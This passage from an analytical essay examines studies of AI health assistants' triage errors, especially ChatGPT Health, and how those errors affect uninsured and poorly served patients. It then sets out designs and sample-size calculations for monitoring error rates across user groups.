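| DKA, with measurements | 16 | 5 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection (both versions) | 128 | 0 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The 52% excludes the four classic emergencies in the last row. Ramaswamy and colleagues added them after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, and ran them on January 27, possibly on a newer version of ChatGPT Health. Across all six scenarios, the miss rate is 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use, because each depends mostly on which emergencies the researchers chose.

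The asthma responses still reveal a weakness. In the version with measurements, the patient had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, and carbon dioxide was building up in the blood, a sign that breathing was failing. ChatGPT Health often identified the warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. All 33 under-triaged responses advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the system recognizes textbook emergencies but does less well when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. That is plausible, but two scenarios are limited evidence for it.

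The answer format also affects the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same 60 vignettes. With the original prompts, these models under-triaged the asthma and DKA vignettes in 17% of responses, and every miss was on the symptoms-only asthma case. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes as a patient might, the under-triage rate was 50% when the models answered freely and 21% when they had to answer with one letter.

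In every miss among the free answers, the model recommended seeing a doctor the same day or soon after, and the scorers put that advice in the "24–48 hours" category. A physician who checked two of these answers considered both appropriate. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore argue that the 52% depends heavily on how it was measured. They are right that it isn't a stable property of today's models. But they didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and the models may have given different advice in different formats, so scoring may not explain all of the difference in results.

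### Patients without test results

People who can't reach a clinician rarely have recent lab results or an examination to describe, so the symptoms-only vignettes resemble their questions most closely. ChatGPT Health picked the right level in 54.6% of these vignettes, compared with 77.9% of those that included measurements.

ChatGPT Health made more errors when it had only symptoms than when it also had measurements, and nearly all of the additional errors were over-triage. Among vignettes with one right answer, it over-triaged in 87 of 240 symptoms-only responses and 32 of 240 with measurements. It under-triaged in 22 and 21. When the right advice was to stay at home and the patient had only symptoms to report, it recommended a doctor in 61 of 64 responses. That mistake is safe for someone with good insurance, but someone without insurance has to pay for an unnecessary visit or ignore the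 advice.

The assistant's stated confidence wouldn't have helped people with little money decide which answers were worth paying a doctor to check here. ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and within a given vignette, confidence did not predict accuracy. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots gave high confidence ratings 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged.

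### When the patient mentions a barrier

Mentioning a barrier to care had no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's advice. In cases that had one right answer and called for a doctor within 48 hours or an emergency room, 16 of 112 responses under-triaged when a barrier was mentioned, compared with 19 of 112 when none was. The odds ratio, which compares versions of the same case, was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 1.95), so the effect of mentioning a barrier could have been anything from an 87% cut in the odds of under-triage to a near doubling.

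A result this uncertain doesn't show that people with and without access got equal treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues say the same about race, attributing a similarly wide interval to sparse events "rather than demonstrated equity". The cases also left little room for an effect. Asthma and DKA accounted for 33 of the 35 under-triaged responses. ChatGPT Health got asthma wrong nearly every time, so a barrier to access could hardly have made it worse, and it never under-triaged DKA when the case included no measurements.

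Even a precise estimate of no effect wouldn't settle the question, because the researchers scored only the level of urgency the assistant chose. If a patient says they have no insurance, a good answer should change, perhaps by mentioning a community clinic that charges by income or explaining what to do if no appointment is available. An assistant that ignored the barrier would score as perfectly fair on this test while giving some people advice they couldn't follow.

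A relative's or friend's opinion that the symptoms were minor changed the advice, but only in borderline cases. The advice differed from the baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and 8 of 240 without (odds ratio 11.7, interval 3.7 to 36.6). Only 21 of these 40 shifts were toward less urgent care, so the remark seems to have made the advice less stable without reliably making it less urgent. Almost all of the advice stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Still, people who can't reach a doctor may be especially likely to ask their family first and then tell the assistant what the family said.

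### Whether "within 48 hours" is usable advice

For someone with a regular doctor, advice to be seen within 48 hours is almost as good as advice to go to the emergency room, as long as the illness doesn't worsen overnight. When they call the office and describe their symptoms, a nurse may tell them to go to the hospital immediately. For someone without a doctor, the same advice may just mean waiting. Nearly a fifth of the adults in KFF's large May survey had tried to get care in the past year and couldn't find a provider with an appointment.

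American emergency rooms must examine anyone who comes in and stabilize them if they have an emergency, whether or not they can pay, though the hospital can bill them later. So the emergency room may be the only source of urgent care open to an uninsured person. If an AI assistant advises that person to go to a doctor's office instead, it sends them to a place that may turn them away.

This gives the asthma result more weight for people with poor access to care than Fraile Navarro and colleagues allow. The physician who considered the same-day advice appropriate presumably assumed the patient could get a same-day appointment. The same problem affects the borderline cases in the ChatGPT Health test, which counts "within 24–48 hours" as acceptable advice for suspected appendicitis, a bleeding stomach and a blood clot in the leg. That advice is reasonable only if the patient can be seen by then.

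Free-text answers can deal with this better than a single letter can. In the replication, 60% of them made the advice depend on something the model didn't know. For the symptoms-only DKA case, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high *or if they couldn't check*. The last condition makes the advice usable for someone who has run out of test strips. Advice to see a doctor could have a similar fallback, such as "If you can't get an appointment today, go to the emergency room." That would send some people there unnecessarily, so this fallback makes sense for asthma that keeps returning after several doses of an inhaler but not for a sore throat.

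### Crisis messages

Uninsured people ask AI about mental health more than others do, so an unreliable response to a crisis puts them at greater risk. ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a free US service. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each in 32 versions, and the banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses. In one scenario, a patient had thought about taking pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal lab results.

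The banner appeared in 17% of responses when the patient had identified a method of suicide, and in 24% when the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method. These results don't fully support Mount Sinai's description of the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", because in each group every banner came from just one of the three scenarios. "Unpredictable" is a better description, and unpredictable alerts are still a serious problem.

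An answer without the banner can still be right otherwise. In the main test, only 1 of 64 responses to psychiatric cases with a single right answer was not urgent enough. But someone who is told to see a doctor within 48 hours and has no doctor would benefit most from a free phone number.

### Compared with the care that is available

Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that these tools should be judged by how they perform in real-world triage, where clinicians currently do better. That comparison is right for people who can choose between an assistant and a good clinician, but for others the alternative is a clinician who often gets the diagnosis wrong, or no clinician at all. Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the ChatGPT Health test, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited.

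Si, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases*, compared chatbots with the primary care available to people in the Chinese city of Luohe. They trained healthy people to act as patients with either asthma or unstable angina, a heart condition that can lead to a heart attack. Each actor gave a main complaint, then used a script to answer any questions. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they held 384 consultations with the free version of ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu. In February 2025, they held 40 with each of two other chatbots and 40 with primary care providers in Luohe.

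| | Primary care providers | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential questions and tests covered | 37.1% | 20.3% | 53.3% | 64.6% |
| Correct diagnosis | 25.0% | 77.3% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one correct drug | 10.0% | 94.3% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 35.0% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one inappropriate drug | 20.0% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
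| Average number of drugs | 0.65 | 4.09 | 5.50 | 5.92 |

The chatbots were far more accurate, but part of their lead comes from the scoring. A consultation counted as correct if *any* of the suggested diagnoses or drugs was right, which favors long lists. When Si and colleagues scored only the first suggestion, ERNIE Bot's accuracy fell to 55.5% for diagnoses and 86.2% for drugs. Both figures are still well above the providers' results. The diagnosis figure is also slightly above the best results from other studies with actors in China, India and Kenya, where providers made the right diagnosis in 12% to 52% of visits.

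Whether a patient would be better off with the chatbot depends on what they do with the list. Someone who could buy all the suggested drugs without a prescription would probably get the right one, along with several others. In most consultations at least one of the drugs was inappropriate, but that includes drugs that were merely unnecessary, so this isn't a rate of injury. Someone who needs a prescription gets a likely diagnosis and a reason to insist on proper treatment. The study's eight measures don't include whether the chatbot or the provider sent the angina patient to hospital, which would probably matter more than any of the drugs.

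The actors also stated their age, wealth, insurance and place of residence. ERNIE Bot diagnosed wealthier and poorer patients about equally well, but it suggested more drugs to the wealthier ones (an average of 4.45, compared with 3.73) and more tests (3.26, compared with 2.93). Si and colleagues describe this as an amplification of inequality. However, so many consultations included an inappropriate drug that receiving more drugs was not clearly an advantage. Receiving fewer would put poorer patients at a disadvantage only if they needed the missing ones. The share who got at least one correct drug was about 2 percentage points lower among poorer patients, a gap small enough to be chance.

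ERNIE Bot made the right diagnosis for 82.3% of patients aged 65 and 72.4% of those aged 55. This gap could well be chance, since six patient traits and eight measures allow 48 comparisons, and two or three would come out significant even if none of the traits mattered. The number of drugs also differed by wealth, and that difference is too strong to be explained this way. There was no sign of worse treatment for rural residents.

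These conversations were with actors, so nobody's health got better or worse. Si and colleagues cite Chinese studies in which language models improved diabetes care in primary care and reception in outpatient clinics. In both settings, staff can notice a mistake, so the benefits may not carry over to someone asking at home.

### The most errors and the largest gain

A group can suffer the most from an assistant's errors and still gain the most from using it, as group B did in the earlier invented example. The same could happen in emergencies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two groups each have 100 emergencies, one with good access to care and the other with poor access. Without an assistant, 85 people with good access get emergency care in time, compared with 50 with poor access. The assistant gives the right advice in 80 cases in each group, and everyone follows it. When it is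 wrong, a clinician corrects the mistake in time for half of the people with good access and a tenth of those with poor access.

| Per 100 emergencies | Good access | Poor access |
|---|---|---|
| Get care in time without the assistant | 85 | 50 |
| Get a wrong answer that nobody corrects | 10 | 18 |
| Get care in time with the assistant | 90 | 82 |
| Worse off because of the assistant | 8.5 | 9 |
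| Better off because of the assistant | 13.5 | 41 |
| Net gain | 5 | 32 |

People with poor access get nearly twice as many uncorrected errors, but their net gain is more than six times as large. The assistant makes almost the same number of people worse off in both groups, because half of the people with poor access would have waited anyway, and a wrong answer that tells them to wait changes nothing. The calculation assumes that wrong answers are equally common among those who would have waited and those who wouldn't. A count of errors by group would therefore exaggerate how much additional injury the assistant causes among people with poor access.

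The real gains are probably much smaller, because people don't simply do what an assistant says. In the Oxford trial, people with an assistant chose the right level of care about as often as people without one. If only one person in ten let the assistant decide, the net gains in the example would shrink to 0.5 and 3.2 per 100 emergencies. Uninsured people use assistants for health more than insured people do. But people in hospital deserts seem to use them less, so rural areas may be benefiting less overall, whatever the gain per question.

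The result also depends on what people do when they have no assistant. Some uninsured people go to the emergency room because they have no doctor. If 90 of the 100 people with poor access would have done that, the assistant would reduce the number who get care in time to 82, and the gain of 32 would become a loss of 8. With these numbers, the assistant helps people with poor access only if fewer than 82 in 100 would have gotten care in time without it. The number could be that high for a stroke, where the need for an ambulance is often obvious. It is probably lower for slowly worsening asthma or early DKA, which people can easily mistake for something minor, but those are also the emergencies that ChatGPT Health got wrong.

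Needless warnings could reduce the gain too. Suppose someone without insurance asks about 20 minor complaints for every real emergency. If the assistant recommends a doctor as often as ChatGPT Health did in the symptoms-only home-care cases, following its advice would mean about 19 unnecessary visits. Few people could afford that, and most would soon start ignoring the advice. They might then also ignore the warning about the real emergency, which would count as a correct answer in an audit.

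## Recording errors and user groups in live conversations

Finding out whether real users in one group get more harmful errors requires subgroup monitoring, which measures error or harm rates separately for defined groups while the assistant is in use. Each sampled conversation must be labeled with whether the answer contained a harmful error and which group the user was in. Both labels are hard to get, and the easiest methods tend to fail for the people at greatest risk.

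### Errors that users report

Users can complain only about errors they notice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues point out in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) that an incomplete answer people trust looks like a complete one. Suppose that 2% of group A's answers contain harmful errors, and that its members notice half of these and report one in ten of those they notice. Group B's error rate is 2.4%, but its members notice only a quarter of the errors and report one in twenty of those. Group A would file one complaint per 1,000 answers and group B only 0.3, although B gets more errors. These numbers are invented, but Spanish speakers in Boston wrote to their own doctors much less often than English speakers, and they may be just as unlikely to write to a software company. Complaints can therefore reveal a new kind of error but can't show which group gets more errors.

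A follow-up survey can ask users, a week or two later, what they did and whether a clinician disagreed with the answer. This provides evidence on A, the chance that someone acts on an error, and U, the chance that nobody corrects it in time, which conversation logs rarely provide. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) studied over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant and note that they could see queries but not outcomes. But surveys undercount errors among people with poor access to care, who may never find out about them. Written surveys miss people who read poorly, and the most seriously injured are unlikely to reply.

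### Errors that clinicians find

Clinicians can find errors that the user missed. Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark is a careful example of how to grade them. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. For each case, the researchers listed the tests, drugs, referrals and other actions that an answer might recommend (4,249 across all cases), and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Errors on actions rated 1 or 9 count as severe if all three physicians agreed, and otherwise drop to a lower tier.

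Depending on the AI system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, compared with 37% for a reference answer that recommended nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a monitor that checks only for false statements could miss most of them. These rates don't apply to the public's questions. The scoring is also strict, since it often counts an action as omitted when the answer implied it but didn't state it.

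This kind of grading can still miss harm to disadvantaged users. The physicians rated medical harm and ignored cost, so a large bill for an unneeded test wouldn't count as harm. Reviewers of live conversations also see only what the user typed, so a bad answer to an incomplete question may look fine.

In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three physicians independently label 2,000 text messages from low-income patients on Medicaid. The physicians largely agreed on which messages described a hazard, with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But finding 165 hazards took 6,000 readings, which is far too slow for a service that handles billions of health messages a week.

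### Errors that another model finds

A model can grade far more answers than clinicians can. NOHARM's automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappas of 0.804 and 0.784). But its task was easier than monitoring live conversations, because physicians had already listed the right and wrong actions for each case. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes a jury of models that apply general principles of harm instead of such a list. This is cheaper, but several models can miss the same errors.

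The grader's instructions also affect the error rate. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), the grader is a model instructed to find "the smallest omission that could cause even very low level of harm", so it will probably flag many good answers. The choice of topics matters too. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions from 0 to 4. On one scenario about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 and Anthropic's Opus 0, but on several others both scored 0. A sample with few questions like the first would make GPT-5.2 look much safer.

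Comparisons between groups suffer most when the grader is stricter with one group than another. The *HealMed* grader's strictness varied by language, which could create an apparent gap between languages or hide a real one. For each language, clinicians who read it therefore have to check a sample of the grades.

Models are also not yet good at choosing which conversations clinicians should read. The most sensitive workflow that Basu and colleagues tested caught 93.9% of the hazards, but it flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages, so it would save clinicians little reading.

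### Injuries in health records

Linking conversations to health records could show whether someone went to hospital after a bad answer. Basu and colleagues were able to link all 2,000 messages to member records because the patients were enrolled in a health plan and had verified their identity. They used the records to describe the patients, not to look for later injuries. Some ChatGPT users have also connected their records. According to OpenAI's *Health privacy policy*, these can include lab results and prescriptions, though agreeing to their use in an answer doesn't permit their use in research.

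Medical records contain the least information about people who rarely see a clinician. Someone who stays home with worsening asthma because an assistant told them to wait may leave no record, while an insured person with the same illness leaves a clinic note and a prescription. Records can also mislead without the conversation, because an emergency room visit that the assistant correctly recommended looks much the same as one delayed by its mistake.

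### Why repeated audits disagree

Even with perfect labels, an audit can give a different result when repeated. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each, through both ChatGPT and the programming interface (API) that most researchers use. They counted the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to the question. When GPT-5.3 answered a question twice through the same route, the two answers shared on average about 65% of these items. The figure was 62% when one answer came from ChatGPT and the other from the API. Most of the variation in medical content therefore came from asking again, and an auditor who asks only once could mistake that variation for a difference between groups.

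The route made a larger difference to how the assistant behaved. GPT-5.3 asked for more information in 54% of responses through the API, 76% in ChatGPT and 91% in ChatGPT Health. But GPT-5.4 asked more often through the API (77%) than in ChatGPT (52%). People with low health literacy probably leave out more details, so an audit through the API could overestimate or underestimate how well the app serves them.

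ChatGPT Health didn't activate for eight of the 50 questions, all of which were about another person's health. A monitor that sampled only from Health would miss conversations like these. OpenAI also reports that more than 70% of early testers' health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space, so the monitor would have missed those too.

### Asking users or guessing their group

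The simplest way to learn a user's group is to ask, but few people answer. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). Those who answer also differ from those who don't. When LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, it got the direction of gaps between groups right but couldn't reliably estimate their size. Asking users about their insurance or reading ability would probably have the same problem, and a long written form would put off the people it is meant to find.

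The alternative is a proxy label, which guesses a user's group from indirect evidence. Language is the easiest proxy to detect. OpenAI labels each user with the language they use in the most messages, and reported in June 2026 that over half of active users mainly use a language other than English. Most of them presumably live where the health system works in their language, so anyone monitoring errors also needs to know the user's country. Even in the United States, someone who writes in Spanish may speak perfect English, while a person with limited English may use a translation program to write in it. Detected language is therefore a good label for comparing answers in Spanish and English, but a poor one for finding everyone with limited English.

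Wording is a weaker guide. Balyan, Crossley and colleagues (2019), in *Using natural language processing and machine learning to classify health literacy*, scored 283,216 messages from 6,941 patients with diabetes. Their measures ranked a patient who reported low health literacy below one who didn't 61% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As Basu and colleagues say, such features describe the message, not the patient. The scores may also become less informative because dictation software fixes spelling and people can ask one assistant to polish a question for another, which would raise average scores without improving anyone's understanding.

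Someone other than the patient often writes the message. In Costa-Gomes and colleagues' data, one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else. In *Care Partner Engagement in Secure Messaging*, Semere, Karter and colleagues (2024) used a program to search portal messages from 7,659 older patients with diabetes for phrases like "I am writing on behalf of". They concluded that 49% of the patients had a relative or friend write for them at least once, and that 95% of those patients had no registered helper. From their counts, the share was about 61% among patients with limited English and 46% among those with some college education. These shares are probably too high, because a single flagged message was enough to count a patient and 36% of flagged messages in a validation test were false alarms. But if the pattern is right, a message's wording is least reliable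 for identifying patients with limited English, the group it is most important to identify, because other people write for them more often.

Location can serve as a proxy for poor access to care, measured by distance to a hospital (as in OpenAI's count of messages from hospital deserts) or by an index of neighborhood deprivation. But it is a weak guide to any one person's access. A fluent, well-educated freelancer who lives beside a hospital may have no insurance and no doctor. Researchers could place her in the right group only by asking her, since neither her wording nor her address would show that she lacks access.

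### Measuring a gap without knowing who is in each group

Lenders face a similar problem because they often don't know applicants' race, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) analyzes the bias that comes from guessing it. One method gives each person the most likely label, while another counts people fractionally, so that someone with a 70% chance of being uninsured counts as 0.7 of an uninsured user. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains that the fractional method is also biased if people who look alike on the proxy get different results depending on their true group. For assistants, that would happen if uninsured people got worse answers than their insured neighbors, which is one of the things a monitor is looking for.

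Suppose that 30% of a neighborhood's users are uninsured, that all users there ask equally often, and that 2% of all answers contain harmful errors. The error rate for uninsured users could be anywhere from zero, if none of the errors went to them, to 6.7%, if all of them did. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) concludes more generally that proxies alone usually aren't enough to determine the size of a gap between groups.

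Analysts can adjust for a proxy's mistakes by using a smaller sample of users whose group membership is known. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), they use the sample to measure the proxy's average score among members of a group and among everyone else. The adjustment works only if the sample resembles the other users. For assistants, the sample would also need labels for errors in the answers, to show whether the proxy's mistakes correlate with worse answers.

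### Getting totals without building profiles

Health conversations are sensitive even without a group label. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used a model to sort 179,057 ChatGPT conversations by privacy risk, with categories for medical record numbers and for stigmatized conditions such as HIV and substance use. Users of online consultations interviewed for *From Patient Burdens to User Agency* (2025) worried about permanent health profiles as well as leaks. A stored label such as "uninsured, limited English" would be part of such a profile.

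Immigration status is the most dangerous label, and a monitor doesn't need it, because language and access cover most of the ways status could affect the harm from an error. But leaving it out doesn't remove the danger, since a list of uninsured Spanish speakers by neighborhood could interest immigration authorities even without it. Insurance details can also harm users, for example if a life insurer sees them next to questions about chest pain. Osoba and colleagues warn that misuse does the most harm to the people the measurement is meant to protect. Those people also lose the benefits of assistants if monitoring frightens them away.

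Several methods release only totals. Microsoft removes names and other identifiers, then has a model turn each conversation into a short English summary, so that no researcher reads the original. That works for counting topics, but a summary of what the user wanted can't show that the answer left out a dose, and it erases the user's wording. A monitor would have to grade the full text before summarizing it. Summaries can also leak details, and *CanaryBench* (2026) tests for such leaks in summaries of conversation clusters.

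In LinkedIn's method, one team holds estimates of members' race and a separate team holds the AI system's results. Software matches the two lists in encrypted form, adds up the results for each group and decrypts only the totals. The company also changes some self-reported answers at random, at a known rate, so that nobody can be sure about any individual. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so members still have to trust the company. Airbnb and Meta involve outside organizations in similar measurements. For health advice, a university could hold the group labels while the developer holds the error grades.

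Totals protect people's privacy only if the groups are fairly large. LinkedIn sets minimum group sizes, and OpenAI ranked languages by growth only if they had at least a million users. These minimums are sensible, but they can leave out speakers of less common languages, who may get the worst answers. Combining several months of data would help more of these groups reach the minimum, but changes would take longer to detect.

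### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the most relevant published figure on errors in live conversations. The share of health responses that automated monitors flagged for at least one factual issue fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could be a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.03%. The measure also doesn't count omissions.

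The 71% fall isn't broken down by language or user group either, and a breakdown could show that the improvement was uneven. If 9% of responses went to people with limited English and their rate hadn't improved at all, a 78% fall for everyone else would still produce a 71% fall overall. OpenAI already assigns users a language, so it could probably split this figure by language without collecting new data.

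Other publications break down use by user group, but not errors. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers age, country and whether the user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that about 45% of Copilot's health conversations were in English.

OpenAI has compared the quality of answers between user groups, but not for health specifically. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed the first messages of stored chats under names associated with different genders and races, and had a model compare the answers. They found no significant differences in quality. They didn't test whether people who write differently get worse answers, because the wording was the same each time. The model's ratings of stereotypes matched human ratings less well for race than for gender.

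### A monitoring design

No single source supplies both labels reliably, but three together could cover most of what each one misses.

The first is a panel of people who agree to take part. Recruiters would find them through clinics and community groups as well as online, and interviewers who speak their language would read the questions aloud. Members would take a short health literacy test and say how well they speak English, whether they have insurance and whether they can reach a clinician. Nobody would ask about immigration status. Members would let clinicians review their health conversations, and would say who typed each one and who the patient was. They would also take a phone call two weeks later. People could join without linking their health records.

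The second part is a stratified sample of ordinary health conversations, drawn separately by country and language, urgency, and free or paid model. It would oversample rare types and then weight them back to their actual share of conversations. If Haitian Creole made up 0.2% of conversations but 10% of the sample, each of those conversations would get a weight of 1/50. A model would grade every sampled answer, and clinicians would check both the flagged answers and a random selection of the rest. Suppose the model flags 5,000 of 100,000 answers and clinicians confirm errors in 20% of them, or 1,000. If 1% of the other 95,000 also contain errors, the model has missed 950, nearly half the total.

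Groups also ask about different things, so the monitor should report two comparisons. The first uses raw error rates, which show how often each group receives errors. The second weights those rates so that the groups have the same mix of topics and urgency, which helps show whether similar questions get similar answers. Even weighted comparisons need careful interpretation, as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows.

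The third part is a standing set of paired prompts in different wordings and languages. Testers would run them several times through the free and paid consumer apps, on a fixed schedule and after every model change. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) offers a way to separate variation in the answers to one group's version from differences between the answers to different groups' versions. The method doesn't use correct answers, so it can't show which version got the worse advice. For that, physicians would have to write a NOHARM-style list of actions for each question. Most of the questions should stay secret. When Wu and colleagues deliberately trained a model on their public cases, it did almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones.

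| Part | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Consented panel | Errors by health literacy, English and access; what people did next; how often proxy labels are wrong | Rare injuries; the experience of people who won't join; behavior unaffected by being observed |
| Stratified sample of conversations | Error rates in real use by language, topic and model; changes over time | Users' true health literacy or access; symptoms they left out; what happened afterwards |
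| Standing paired prompts | Whether wording or language alone changes the answer; sudden changes after an update | How often real users ask such questions; effects of memory and personal settings; injuries |

The gap on personal settings could matter. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health advice to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Tests in fresh accounts wouldn't reproduce that kind of tailoring, but a panel member's conversations might show it.

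Differences between the parts' results would help locate a problem. If Spanish speakers get more errors in the live sample but not in the paired prompts, they may be leaving out more details or using a weaker model, and improving the assistant's Spanish wouldn't fix either. If error rates are equal in the live sample but panel members without a doctor are hurt more often, the answers may need a fallback for people who can't get an appointment.

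## How much data it takes to find a gap between groups

A monitor needs thousands of conversations to find a gap between groups, even if all its labels are right. Harmful errors are probably rare, and chance can easily hide a difference between two small percentages or make one appear. Wrong labels increase the number of conversations needed and can also create gaps that don't exist.

### Comparing two error rates

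Suppose that 3% of the answers to one group contain harmful errors, compared with 2% for everyone else. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard formula for the number of graded conversations each group must supply:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two groups had the same error rate, the test would still report a gap 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real gap of p₁ − p₂ 80% of the time. With rates of 3% and 2%, the bracket comes to 0.0487, and n is 7.85 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800.

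Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps take far more data to detect. Detecting 4% against 2% takes about 1,100 conversations per group, but detecting 2.4% against 2%, the gap in the invented example at the start, takes about 21,000. Rare errors also take more data to compare. If the rates were 0.3% and 0.2% instead of 3% and 2%, each group would need about 39,000 conversations.

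If the group makes up 5% of users, a simple random sample must include about 76,000 conversations to contain 3,800 of the group's. That is more than necessary, because the sample would also contain 72,000 conversations from everyone else, and a very large comparison group partly makes up for a small group of interest. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) provides a formula for unequal groups. By that formula, about 47,000 conversations would give 80% power, and 76,000 would give about 94%.

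A stratified sample with 3,800 conversations from each group needs only about 7,600 in total, but the developer must know each user's group before drawing it. That is possible for language but not for health literacy. Stratification matters much less for common groups, however. If 36% of users have low health literacy, a simple random sample of about 8,700 conversations would be enough.

Grading even 7,600 conversations is a lot of work for clinicians. If three physicians graded each one, they would do about 23,000 readings, nearly four times as many as in the study of Medicaid patients' text messages.

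The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, but one person's conversations often share a problem, such as a missing detail about a chronic illness. If each member of a panel contributed ten conversations and the correlation between errors in one person's conversations were 0.05, the panel would need 45% more conversations than the formula gives. Sampling one conversation per person avoids this increase.

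### Wrong group labels

Suppose that 70% of the people flagged as members of the group really are members, and that 2% of the comparison group are members too. The flagged group's observed error rate is then 2.7% (0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 2%), and the comparison group's is 2.02%. The gap shrinks from 1 point to about 0.7, and the sample needed roughly doubles, to about 7,800 per group. If only half of the flagged people were members, the sample needed would be nearly four times the original, or about 15,000 per group.

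This calculation assumes that labeling mistakes are unrelated to who gets errors. When they are related, wrong labels can also exaggerate a gap, as *Fairness Under Unawareness* shows for lending. For example, two neighborhoods might have the same number of users. In the first, 60% of users are uninsured and everyone has a 3% error rate, perhaps because most people there use a free model. In the second, 20% are uninsured and everyone has a 2% error rate. The true error rates are 2.75% for uninsured users and 2.33% for insured users, a gap of about 0.4 percentage points. An analyst who labels everyone in the first neighborhood uninsured and everyone in the second insured will find a gap of 1 point. Counting each person as partly uninsured and partly insured, in proportion to their neighborhood's rates, would give the right answer here, but only because insurance makes no difference to error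 rates within either neighborhood.

### Grader errors

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it leaves alone. With 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, two groups with true error rates of 2% and 3% appear to have rates of 3.6% and 4.3%. In the group with the lower rate, the grader correctly flags 1.6% of all answers (80% of 2%) and wrongly flags another 2.0% (2% of 98%), so more than half of its flags are false.

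The table shows how each kind of mistake changes a comparison between true rates of 2% and 3%. The last row assumes the two kinds are unrelated.

| Labels | Visible error rates | Visible gap (points) | Conversations needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 2.0% and 3.0% | 1.00 | 3,800 |
| Wrong group labels | 2.0% and 2.7% | 0.68 | 7,800 |
| Grader errors | 3.6% and 4.3% | 0.78 | 9,800 |
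| Both | 3.6% and 4.1% | 0.53 | 20,600 |

More data can make up for all of this if the grader is equally accurate in both groups. If it isn't, more data only makes the wrong result look more certain. Suppose both groups have a true error rate of 2%, but the grader's specificity is 97% in one of them. That group's visible rate is 4.5% instead of 3.6%, a false gap of about one point, as large as the real gap in the earlier example. If the grader flags correct answers more often in the group with fewer true errors, the ranking can reverse. The group with a true rate of 2% would appear at 4.5% and the one with a true rate of 3% at 4.3%.

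Specificity matters so much because nearly all answers are acceptable. When the true error rate is 2%, a one-point change in specificity moves the visible rate by 0.98 points, while a one-point change in sensitivity moves it by 0.02 points.

### Checking the grader in each group

If clinicians have measured the grader's accuracy, an old formula from disease screening recovers the true rate:

*true rate = (visible rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

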